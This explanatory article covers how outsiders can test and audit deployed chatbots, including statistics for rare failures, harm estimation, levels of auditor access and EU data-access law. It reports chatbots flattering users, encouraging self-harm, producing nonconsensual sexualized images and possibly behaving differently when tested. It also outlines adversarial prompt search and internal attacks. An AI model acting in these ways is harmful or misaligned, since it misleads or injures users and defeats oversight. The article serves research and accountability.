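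The Volkswagen case is a precedent for companies gaming tests, but it isn't evidence that any AI company does so. It does show why a tester should not rely only on accounts that the provider can identify. The journalist could ask 20 customers to each put five of the questions to the chatbot from their own accounts. If none of the 100 answers were failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for those accounts would still be about 3%, or higher if answers within an account are alike, so this check can't detect a small difference. It would probably catch one as large as Volkswagen's. If the chatbot failed 0.3% of the time for the journalist and 40 times as often, or 12% of the time, for customers, 100 independent answers would almost certainly include a failure.

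A tester who worries both that the provider has singled out the account and that the model recognizes the questions as tests needs real users asking realistic questions. Changing only the accounts or only the questions would leave one of these problems in place.

### Searching where failures are likely

Testers can create a rare condition deliberately instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. In the example with pounds and kilograms, one in 100,000 random test prompts would give a weight in pounds, and half of those would produce an adult dose. The journalist would need about 600,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the journalist suspects a problem with units and writes every weight in pounds, five prompts give a 97% chance.

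A targeted search also makes a null result more useful. If the journalist asks 300 different questions with weights in pounds and finds no adult doses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for such questions. The result doesn't cover conditions the journalist didn't think of, such as a parent who asks in Polish or mentions that the child has already had a cold remedy. A report of a null result should therefore list the conditions the tester tried.

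Varied prompts help for the same reason. In the earlier example, replacing 50 questions asked 20 times each with 1,000 different questions could lower the bound from 6% to 0.3% without extra answers. Companies can make tests more realistic by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, has a new model continue recent conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how often it will misbehave after release. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations because they are private. Outsiders can still imitate the style and subjects of public chat logs or conversations that volunteers donate.

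Before trusting a null result, the tester should also check that the test can find the fault. The journalist could send the same questions through an API to a model whose system prompt tells it to read every weight as kilograms. If the test still finds no adult doses, something is wrong with the prompts or the grading.

### Forecasting from near-failures

A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on the hundredth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's chance of producing the harmful behavior, takes the ten prompts with the highest chances, and extends the trend in those chances to predict what will happen with many more prompts than the tester can send.

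Let $Q(n)$ be the failure chance that only 1 prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where the tester fits $C$ and $k$ to the data. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose the journalist sends 1,000 questions 100 times each and finds the rates in the first two rows of this table. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, $-\ln Q$ shrinks by a third, and the forecast assumes that it keeps doing so:

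| Number of prompts | Failure chance of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | Test |
| 10,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 26% | Forecast |

If the journalist had sent each question only once, the test could easily have found no failures. The repeats show that some questions are already risky, and the forecast suggests that the worst of 100,000 questions would get an unsafe answer about a quarter of the time.

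Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the combinations of test size, larger sample and model they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and these errors matter most for safety because they give false reassurance. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, not just the worst, was too low 72% of the time.

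The method can therefore forecast results for about 100 times as many prompts as were tested, usually with less than a tenfold error. The researchers also made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts, but they did not check any forecasts at the scale of a popular chatbot, which can receive billions of queries a day.

In most of these experiments, the researchers read the chance of a particular harmful answer directly from the model's probabilities. Many outside testers can't see these probabilities, so they would have to estimate the chance by sending each prompt repeatedly. The researchers tried this with 10,000 prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, each sent at least 100 times, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. A tester can send 100,000 messages through an API, but sending them through a chat product would take nearly 12 weeks at the Stanford team's pace of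 150 questions every three hours.

The method also needs some near-failures. If all 1,000 questions get 100 safe answers each, there is no trend to extend. The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, so it can't predict failures on prompts that use pounds from a test that used only kilograms. It also doesn't correct for a model that recognizes that it is being tested.

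If 300 of the journalist's 1,000 questions gave the child's weight in pounds, the journalist could report the null result like this: "Between March 3 and 5, we asked the pharmacy's chatbot 1,000 different questions about paracetamol for children, 300 of them with the child's weight in pounds. It never recommended an adult dose. We can't rule out that it does so in up to 3 of every 1,000 answers to questions like ours, or up to 1 in 100 when the weight is in pounds."

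## Moving from harmful answers to harm done to people

To estimate how many customers the pharmacy's chatbot injures, the journalist would need several numbers besides the 6% failure rate from the test:

$$H = N \times p \times (a_1 - a_0) \times d$$

$N$ is the number of customers who ask about a second dose too soon, and $p$ is the share of them who get the unsafe answer. Of the customers who get it, $a_1$ is the share who take the tablets early, and $a_0$ is the share who would have done so even if the chatbot had told them to wait. $d$ is the chance that an early dose makes someone ill.

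Suppose 10,000 customers ask in a year, and the chatbot gives 6% of them, or 600, unsafe advice. If 60% of the 600 take the tablets early, and 10% of the 600 would have done so without the advice, the advice leads to 300 extra early doses. If 1 early dose in 100 makes someone ill, the unsafe answers make three people ill. The journalist measured only the 6%, and that figure applies to customers only if their questions resemble the test questions.

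A product with a low failure rate can therefore do more harm than one with a high rate. Suppose unsafe advice raises the share of people who take the tablets early by 50 percentage points on two websites:

| Website | People who ask | Unsafe answers | Extra early doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small health site | 1,000 | 50% | 250 |
| Large pharmacy chain | 1,000,000 | 1% | 5,000 |

The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 customers would have taken an early dose without the chatbot. With it, 360 of the 600 customers who get unsafe advice take one, as do 940 of the 9,400 who get safe advice, for a total of 1,300. That is 300 more early doses than with a chatbot that always gives safe advice, but 700 fewer than with no chatbot. The journalist could report the 300 and the chain could advertise the 700, and both figures would be correct, so anyone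 who publishes such a figure should state the comparison behind it.

### People who reported harm

Researchers can study the later steps by reading the chatbot conversations of people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. The researchers found participants through a survey, referrals from journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organization for people emotionally harmed by AI.

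The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labeled them for 28 features, such as delusional beliefs or a chatbot's claims to have feelings. In a check of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

They confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help soon after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. It also encouraged some users' violent thoughts, though the paper gives the share as a third in some places and 17% in another. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Tests with simulated users, such as the Princeton study of delusional conversations, can't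 show what happens to a person afterwards.

But the 19 logs can't show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many users had similar conversations. The participants were willing and able to report what had happened, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The 9.9% describes 69 messages, many of which may have come from a few people, so it isn't a failure rate for suicidal users in general.

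The study also had no comparison group. Moore and colleagues found flattery and similar behavior in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, or more than 80% according to another passage in the paper. If chatbots flatter unharmed users just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. Researchers could compare these logs with logs from similar users who reported no harm, which epidemiologists call a case-control study.

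Even a difference between the groups might not show what caused the harm. For example, Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and talk for longer. The study had no data on diagnoses or medical outcomes, and Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

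### Experiments on people

Researchers can test cause and effect by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed the person's actions in half of the design and disapproved of them in the other half.

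People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than the other group. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologize or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants read a reply about an imagined quarrel, and the effects were roughly twice as large. A tester who relied on imagined quarrels might therefore overestimate the effect on people with real ones.

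The same paper measured how often models flatter. It gave eleven models 2,000 Reddit quarrels in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The paper also cites a finding that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI. These figures cover several steps of the chain, but multiplying them wouldn't give the number of damaged relationships. The Reddit quarrels may differ from the ones people usually bring to chatbots, and the experiments mostly measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships.

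Participants also said they were 13% more likely to return to the endorsing model. Flattery could therefore lead more people to ask a chatbot for advice, as well as change what they do with it.

The experiments had no neutral group, so the one-point gap could exist because endorsement raised people's confidence, disapproval lowered it, or both. Compared with asking nobody, getting a flattering answer might therefore change a person's confidence by less than the full gap. Cheng and colleagues report that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as agreement.

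A longer experiment shows why comparison groups matter. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a chatbot about their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a survey.

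Participants felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, at about the same rate with and without personalization. The researchers therefore attribute the increase to repeated use. If everyone had used a personalized chatbot, they might have credited personalization with the whole increase. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how five days of thinking and answering questions about relationships would have affected people who didn't use one.

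One of the more worrying results is that people in the memory group and the group without personalization were less comfortable asking other people for advice after the study than before it. People in the survey group showed no such decline. Using a chatbot may have caused the decline, but confirming that would require a comparison group that didn't use one.

The memory group's chatbot also had extra instructions in its system prompt, so the groups differed in more than the information their chatbots received. After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalization, even though the chatbot had no memories to use yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions may explain this. Other limits are that the researchers chose the topics, paid the participants and worked for a company that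 develops AI.

Experiments can't ethically measure the worst harms. When a model escalated the emotional content of conversations in a pilot, the Google DeepMind team changed the model's instructions to prevent this. Because such studies protect participants, they mostly measure milder effects.

The share of people who act on advice also depends on how the chatbot presents it. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships, and another in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. The pharmacy's customers might follow a confident explanation more often than a bare "yes", so the journalist can't take $a_1$ from a study that used different answers.

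### What companies can count

Companies have access to users' conversations, so they can estimate how many users are in a risky situation. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

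These figures estimate $N$, the number of people for whom a bad answer could be especially dangerous. They don't show that ChatGPT harmed 1.2 million people, since many may have been suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have got help from it.

The 1.2 million could be far off even as an estimate of $N$. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose its detector catches 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. The correction for grading errors would reduce 0.15% to about 0.06%, or roughly 445,000 people, and two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. If the detector instead missed many indirect references to suicide, the published figure would be too low. The announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates or explain whether OpenAI corrected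 for them, and outsiders can't repeat the count.

The 9% failure rate comes from OpenAI's deliberately hard test of conversations about self-harm and suicide, so multiplying it by the 1.2 million people wouldn't give the number of bad answers. For real use, OpenAI reports only that answers falling short of its standards became 65% less common. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people affected would differ tenfold. To find the actual rate, outsiders need usage data, which the law may let some researchers request.

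### When the output is the injury

Some outputs harm people even if nobody believes or acts on them. When a chatbot publicly posts a sexualized image of a real person without their consent, the image itself wrongs that person. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which showed that the harm can include isolation and a sense of existential threat.

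For such images, a tester has to establish that the image is sexual, that it shows a real person and that the person didn't consent. The tester doesn't need to find out what anyone did next. If Grok had refused, someone might have made the same image with another tool. That matters for estimating how much abuse Grok added, but Grok's image still injured the person it shows.

Grok's replies on X are public, so outsiders could study what it produced for real users instead of relying on their own prompts. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

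The Times, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the research group AI Forensics each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual or showed people in little clothing. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, did the AI Forensics analysis. All three used AI models to help classify the images:

| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | None given |
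| New York Times | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% | 3.0 million |

Chance can't explain much of the difference between these shares. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualized, so the margin of error is only 0.7 percentage points. The three groups counted different things over different periods, and their AI models may have made different mistakes. The center's estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children is less certain because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Even if every label was right, the 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to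 28,000.

xAI responded to the center's estimate with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, raised a more specific objection, that the figure may be inflated because the center didn't analyze users' requests. It also didn't examine the original photos, The Independent reported, so it couldn't tell edited photos from entirely new images, or know whether the originals were already sexualized or the people had consented.

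An image of an invented woman in a bikini could therefore count toward the three million without harming a real person. One person may also appear in many of the images counted. Belanger wrote that "perhaps millions were harmed", but the estimates don't establish that.

Fontana and colleagues came closer to counting cases of harm to people. X had refused a data request they made under an EU law, so they used ten accounts to collect public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026. They analyzed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a model flagged 2,643 where a user seemed to have requested sexualized imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those analyzed. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the image. The other 1,469, or 2.94% of those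 analyzed, referred to someone else.

When a user asks for an image of someone else, that person is much less likely to have consented, though the request doesn't prove that they refused. The researchers couldn't retrieve images from another 1,436 conversations. If users or X had deleted many of those images because they were abusive, the true share would be higher.

The drop from 65% in January to about 3% doesn't measure how well X's restrictions worked, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. AI Forensics repeated its own measure and reported in *Grok Unleashed Updated* that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by January 13–14. That is better evidence of a real decline in such images among Grok's public replies. But X's restrictions didn't extend to Grok's separate app and website, according to Conger and colleagues,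 and outsiders can't count the images people make there in private.

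## Matching each open question to the access that would answer it

After all these tests, the journalist still doesn't know why the pharmacy's chatbot gives unsafe advice or how many customers get it. No single kind of access would answer every open question. A complete copy of the model, for example, wouldn't show how often customers ask about a second dose. This table gives the least access that could answer each question:

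| Open question | Least access that could answer it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the chatbot changed since the test? | Dated records of every change to the product | The chain and the AI company |
| What causes the unsafe answers? | A test copy of the product with settings the tester can change | The chain, with the AI company's help |
| How many customers get them? | Counts of what customers ask, or a random sample of conversations | The chain |
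| Do customers get the same answers as testers? | A research endpoint (a route for automated testing) that runs the same system as the product | The chain |
| Does a rare condition trigger failures? | The model's internals | The AI company |
| Did the company know about the problem? | Internal test results, decision records and staff interviews | The chain and the AI company |

### Records, settings and samples

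To find out when a change was made, the journalist needs a log that covers the model, system prompt, filters, routing and search tool. The chain could keep the system prompt private by publishing only a content hash of its text, like the ones Replicate uses for models. The hash would change with any edit to the prompt.

To find a cause, a tester needs to switch parts of the product on and off. The earlier example, with a badly laid-out product page and a limit on answer length, has four combinations to test, and 100 answers for each would reveal the jump from 1% to 20% when both are present. Six suspected parts would give $2^6 = 64$ combinations, so the tester should first use records of the bad conversations to shorten the list.

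The journalist could estimate how many customers get unsafe advice by combining the failure rates from the tests with the share of customers who push for an early second dose. The chain could disclose only that share, so nobody outside the company would have to read private conversations.

The estimate would be wrong if real customers pressure the AI in ways that the journalist's prompts don't imitate. A random sample of real conversations avoids that problem. If about 1.4% of conversations contained unsafe advice, a sample of 2,000 would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

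A research endpoint would let testers send thousands of questions to the real product automatically. It would have to include the product's instructions, filters and search tool, and ideally let testers set up accounts with a history. Because the chain could give researchers a safer version than the public gets, the journalist should also enter some of the questions on the public website and compare the two sets of answers with an equality test.

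### What a look inside the model adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need much more than prompts and answers. There are too many possible prompts to cover, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

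The paper distinguishes several levels of access. Grey-box access reveals some of a model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Suppose the pharmacy's model starts its answer to a dangerous question with "Yes" once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, but a tester who can see the probabilities could read the chance of a "Yes" from a single try.

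White-box access is full access to the model's weights and internal calculations, with the ability to train it further. It allows four kinds of test that outsiders can't run on a closed model:

1. **Guided search.** Software calculates how small changes to a prompt would raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer, and uses this to search for prompts that fail.
2. **Internal attacks.** The tester changes the numbers inside the model directly, without looking for words that would have the same effect.
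3. **Further training.** The tester trains the model on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that safety training had suppressed come back.
4. **Interpretability.** The tester studies what information the model represents internally and how it uses that information.

Guided search often finds strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to try. Casper and colleagues note that outsiders can find such strings on an open model and then try them on a closed one, a method that worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Because a worried parent would never type such a string, these failures are better evidence of the risk from deliberate attacks than of the risk to the pharmacy's customers.

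Withstanding an internal attack can be stronger evidence of a model's safety than withstanding ordinary prompts, because the attack is a harder test. But a model that fails this test may still be safe in practice, since there may be no message that would put it in the same internal state.

Interpretability could, in principle, provide evidence that a failure won't happen, which is hard to get from black-box testing. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal calculations whether the user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of good answers. The example is optimistic, because the user's statement is part of the prompt and a capable model will almost certainly represent it somewhere. The auditor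 would then have to show that the model doesn't use the information, which is harder. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

White-box access to the model also doesn't cover the rest of the product. If the pharmacy's search tool retrieves a page with the wrong dose, testers won't find the error by inspecting the model's weights. The paper's title is right about rare conditions and causes inside the model, but a single saved answer is enough to prove that a chatbot can give dangerous advice.

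### What documents and staff add

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a company built and deployed a system, including its code, training data and internal test results. This information helps auditors decide what to test. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, auditors can look for biases that group might have passed on. Training data can also reveal problems that prompting would probably miss. Researchers examining widely used training datasets have found child-abuse-related material that earlier checks had overlooked.

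Documents can also show what a company knew. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but they learned about the expert testers' earlier doubts only because OpenAI published them afterwards. An auditor with access to internal test reports could have read about those doubts before the release.

Written records may not match what staff do, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to interview employees as well. The pharmacy chain's policy might require a pharmacist to approve every change to the system prompt, and its records might show a signature for each one. But an engineer could explain in an interview that the pharmacist signs them all at the end of the month. Interviews can't show how the chatbot behaves, so auditors still have to test it.

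### Access without handing over the model

Companies object that auditors could leak their models. A leaked model could help competitors, and criminals could remove its safeguards. Structured access is meant to reduce this risk by letting outsiders run agreed tests while the company keeps control of the model.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) investigates what access outside researchers need. Casper and colleagues draw on that work when they propose research APIs, which would let auditors run white-box tests on the company's servers without copying the weights. In another version, the company gives auditors a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then runs the tests on the real model and data.

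Auditors who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Auditors would also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

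These safeguards aren't complete. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal data would let someone reconstruct a model's weights, and they say that designing an API that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small models that weren't in public use. Security is therefore a good reason to control access to weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold the dates on which the system prompt changed.

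### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is hard to interpret if readers don't know what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most advanced models:

| Level | Main access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several model versions through an API, output probabilities, safety filters that can be switched off, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
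| AAL-2 | Some model internals, internal safety documents, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | All models and training data, any decision or relevant employee, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

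The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. The costs are loose estimates. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became standard.

At AAL-1, auditors mostly have to trust what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that a few weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability. This null result has the same limits as the journalist's 1,000 safe answers. At AAL-2 and above, auditors also check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed, so they can detect some unannounced updates and special versions made for testers.

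The access listed for the first two levels doesn't include a random sample of users' conversations, so a company could pay $1 million for an audit that doesn't show how many people get harmful answers. The levels measure how much readers can trust an auditor's conclusions about a company, and an audit at a higher level doesn't necessarily answer more of the questions in the first table.

Cost is a serious objection to the upper levels, and most newsrooms could not afford even AAL-1. The cheaper options in the first table are more realistic for the pharmacy chain, which could count what customers ask or publish a change log without paying for an audit.

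### What EU law lets researchers request

Most of this access depends on a company's consent, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some data. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which means that they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the act provides two routes, described in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025):

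| | Publicly accessible data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits, who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding | Researchers who also belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge |
| Where they apply | The company | A national regulator |
| How long it takes | The company must respond "without undue delay" | The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons |

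On both routes, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to public health, children, elections and fundamental rights. Researchers must also protect personal data and request only the data they need.

The regulator in the country where the company is established decides on applications for non-public data. If it approves an application, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes, for instance because it doesn't have the data. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions, such as making researchers work in a secure computing environment, but they aren't an automatic reason for refusal.

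The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives examples of what vetted researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, results of A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a product), and changelogs for moderation systems. These could help answer questions about prevalence, undisclosed trials and changes to filters. The Weizenbaum Institute adds that researchers can request internal documentation, which could show what a company knew. The regulation's examples don't include a model's weights or permission to change a setting and observe the result. The list isn't exhaustive, but researchers who want to find a cause or a hidden condition may get little help from Article 40.

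### ChatGPT's designation

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months before the extra duties begin, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from August 31 runs to the end of December, as PPC Land (2026) reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, wrongly gives the end of November.

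It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions both with and without searching the web. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* relays a Politico report that the designation may exclude most conversations. A request for the names of election candidates would probably fall under the act, but a discussion about whom to vote for might not. The Commission hadn't published the full text of the decision when the article appeared, so experts couldn't say exactly what OpenAI has to do.

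The DSA requires companies to assess risks from a service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a related system, which would bring it into the assessment. They also mention a less encouraging precedent, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service.

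Even if the act covers the chat function, researchers won't automatically get to read private chats. Article 40(12) applies only to data that anyone can see in the product, and most ChatGPT answers are visible to only one user. The article is more useful for studying Grok's public replies on X, although X refused the request from Fontana and colleagues. For private chats, researchers would have to use Article 40(4) and persuade the regulator that they need the data and can protect it.

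That route could help test OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. Vetted researchers could ask for the detector's error rates and check a sample of conversations in a secure environment, exporting only the totals. But a regulator might reject the request if it decides such conversations have too little to do with search. A study of how ChatGPT's web searches answer medical questions would have a stronger legal basis. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

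The privacy objection is strongest for this kind of data, because people tell chatbots about their health and their relatives. The regulation requires researchers to assess the risks to personal data, and it lets regulators require a secure environment. Researchers can reduce the risk further by asking only for counts when those would answer their question.

The pharmacy's chatbot almost certainly has far fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the journalist can't use Article 40 to get the chain's records.

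### When research data doesn't match what users see

A right to data is useful only if the data reflect what people see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked this for Instagram and TikTok. They used sock puppet accounts that followed political content during the 2024 US election on Instagram and the 2025 German election on TikTok. Their software recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, which they then searched for in the companies' research tools.

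The tools found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, they provided 17% of the data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram sends. Some of the missing fields appeared to record whether the platform had flagged a post or limited its spread.

The 50% figure for Instagram reflects an old rule under which Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 100 followers in November 2025, and 97.5% of the same posts would meet it. The figures for data fields come from a single Instagram post and an earlier study of TikTok in 2023.

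The TikTok results show that many posts disappear, which a lower threshold wouldn't fix. By March 4, 2025, users or TikTok had deleted or hidden about 23% of the posts. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Researchers who study elections with TikTok's tool would therefore miss many of the posts that matter most to them.

Samples of chatbot conversations could have the same flaw. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations contain unsafe advice, and users later delete half of those but only 10% of the rest. The remaining sample would contain 100 unsafe conversations and 8,820 safe ones, so researchers would calculate a failure rate of 1.1% instead of the true 2%. They should ask how many conversations are missing and why, and compare the sample with conversations that volunteers save as they happen.

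Research tools can also let a company watch the researchers. TikTok can monitor all the work non-academic researchers do in the computing environment it offers them, and its employees check larger queries before releasing the results, according to *TikTok's Research API* (2025). For non-public data under Article 40(4), the regulation allows a third party to run the environment instead.

### Evaluators who need the company's consent

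Outside the EU's rules, a company can usually decide who gets access and withdraw it later. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators typically work under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if their pay doesn't depend on the findings.

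Brundage and colleagues propose rules like those for financial auditors. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between companies and auditing firms would have to wait before working on related audits. Auditing firms would also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but staying below that may be hard when only a few companies build the most advanced models. The paper therefore also calls for research into ways to fund audits without having companies choose and pay their own auditors.

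Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because it can give the public and regulators false confidence. A company that controls the terms of an audit could choose a narrow test and advertise the result as general approval. Readers can guard against this if the audit report lists the access the auditor had and any access the company refused.

Auditors also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. Companies need confidentiality rules, but employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. An access agreement could help by stating in advance which staff may speak to the evaluator and on which subjects. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels for employees to report that a company has withheld information.

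### What access cannot fix

Even with full access, an auditor can't recover records that nobody kept. If the pharmacy chain didn't save the system prompt it used in March, an auditor who arrives in June can't read it. The journalist should therefore ask the chain to preserve its records as soon as the tests reveal a problem, even if the chain hasn't agreed to share them.

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and they want the conclusion to expire when those conditions change.

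More data also won't settle disagreements about what counts as harm, such as whether a warning at the end of an answer makes the advice safe.

Finally, a company's records usually don't cover what happens after a conversation ends. Even if the chain handed over every chat about paracetamol, the journalist would learn only which customers got unsafe advice. To find out whether the advice made them ill, someone would have to contact those customers or get permission to see their medical records, and then compare their health with that of similar customers who got safe advice.

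## Checking what terms of service, law and safe harbors permit

Outside testers don't need a company's help to send questions to its chatbot, but the way they send them may break the company's rules or the law. Suppose the journalist plans a larger test of the pharmacy's chatbot. A script will operate the website and send 3,000 messages from the accounts of 20 invented customers. Some of the messages will try to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules. Audits like this can run into five kinds of trouble in the United States:

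| Risk | What could trigger it | Who can act | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Anything the terms forbid | The company | Which tests the company tolerates |
| Lawsuit for breach of contract | The script, the false names or the harmful prompts | The company | What damages a court would award |
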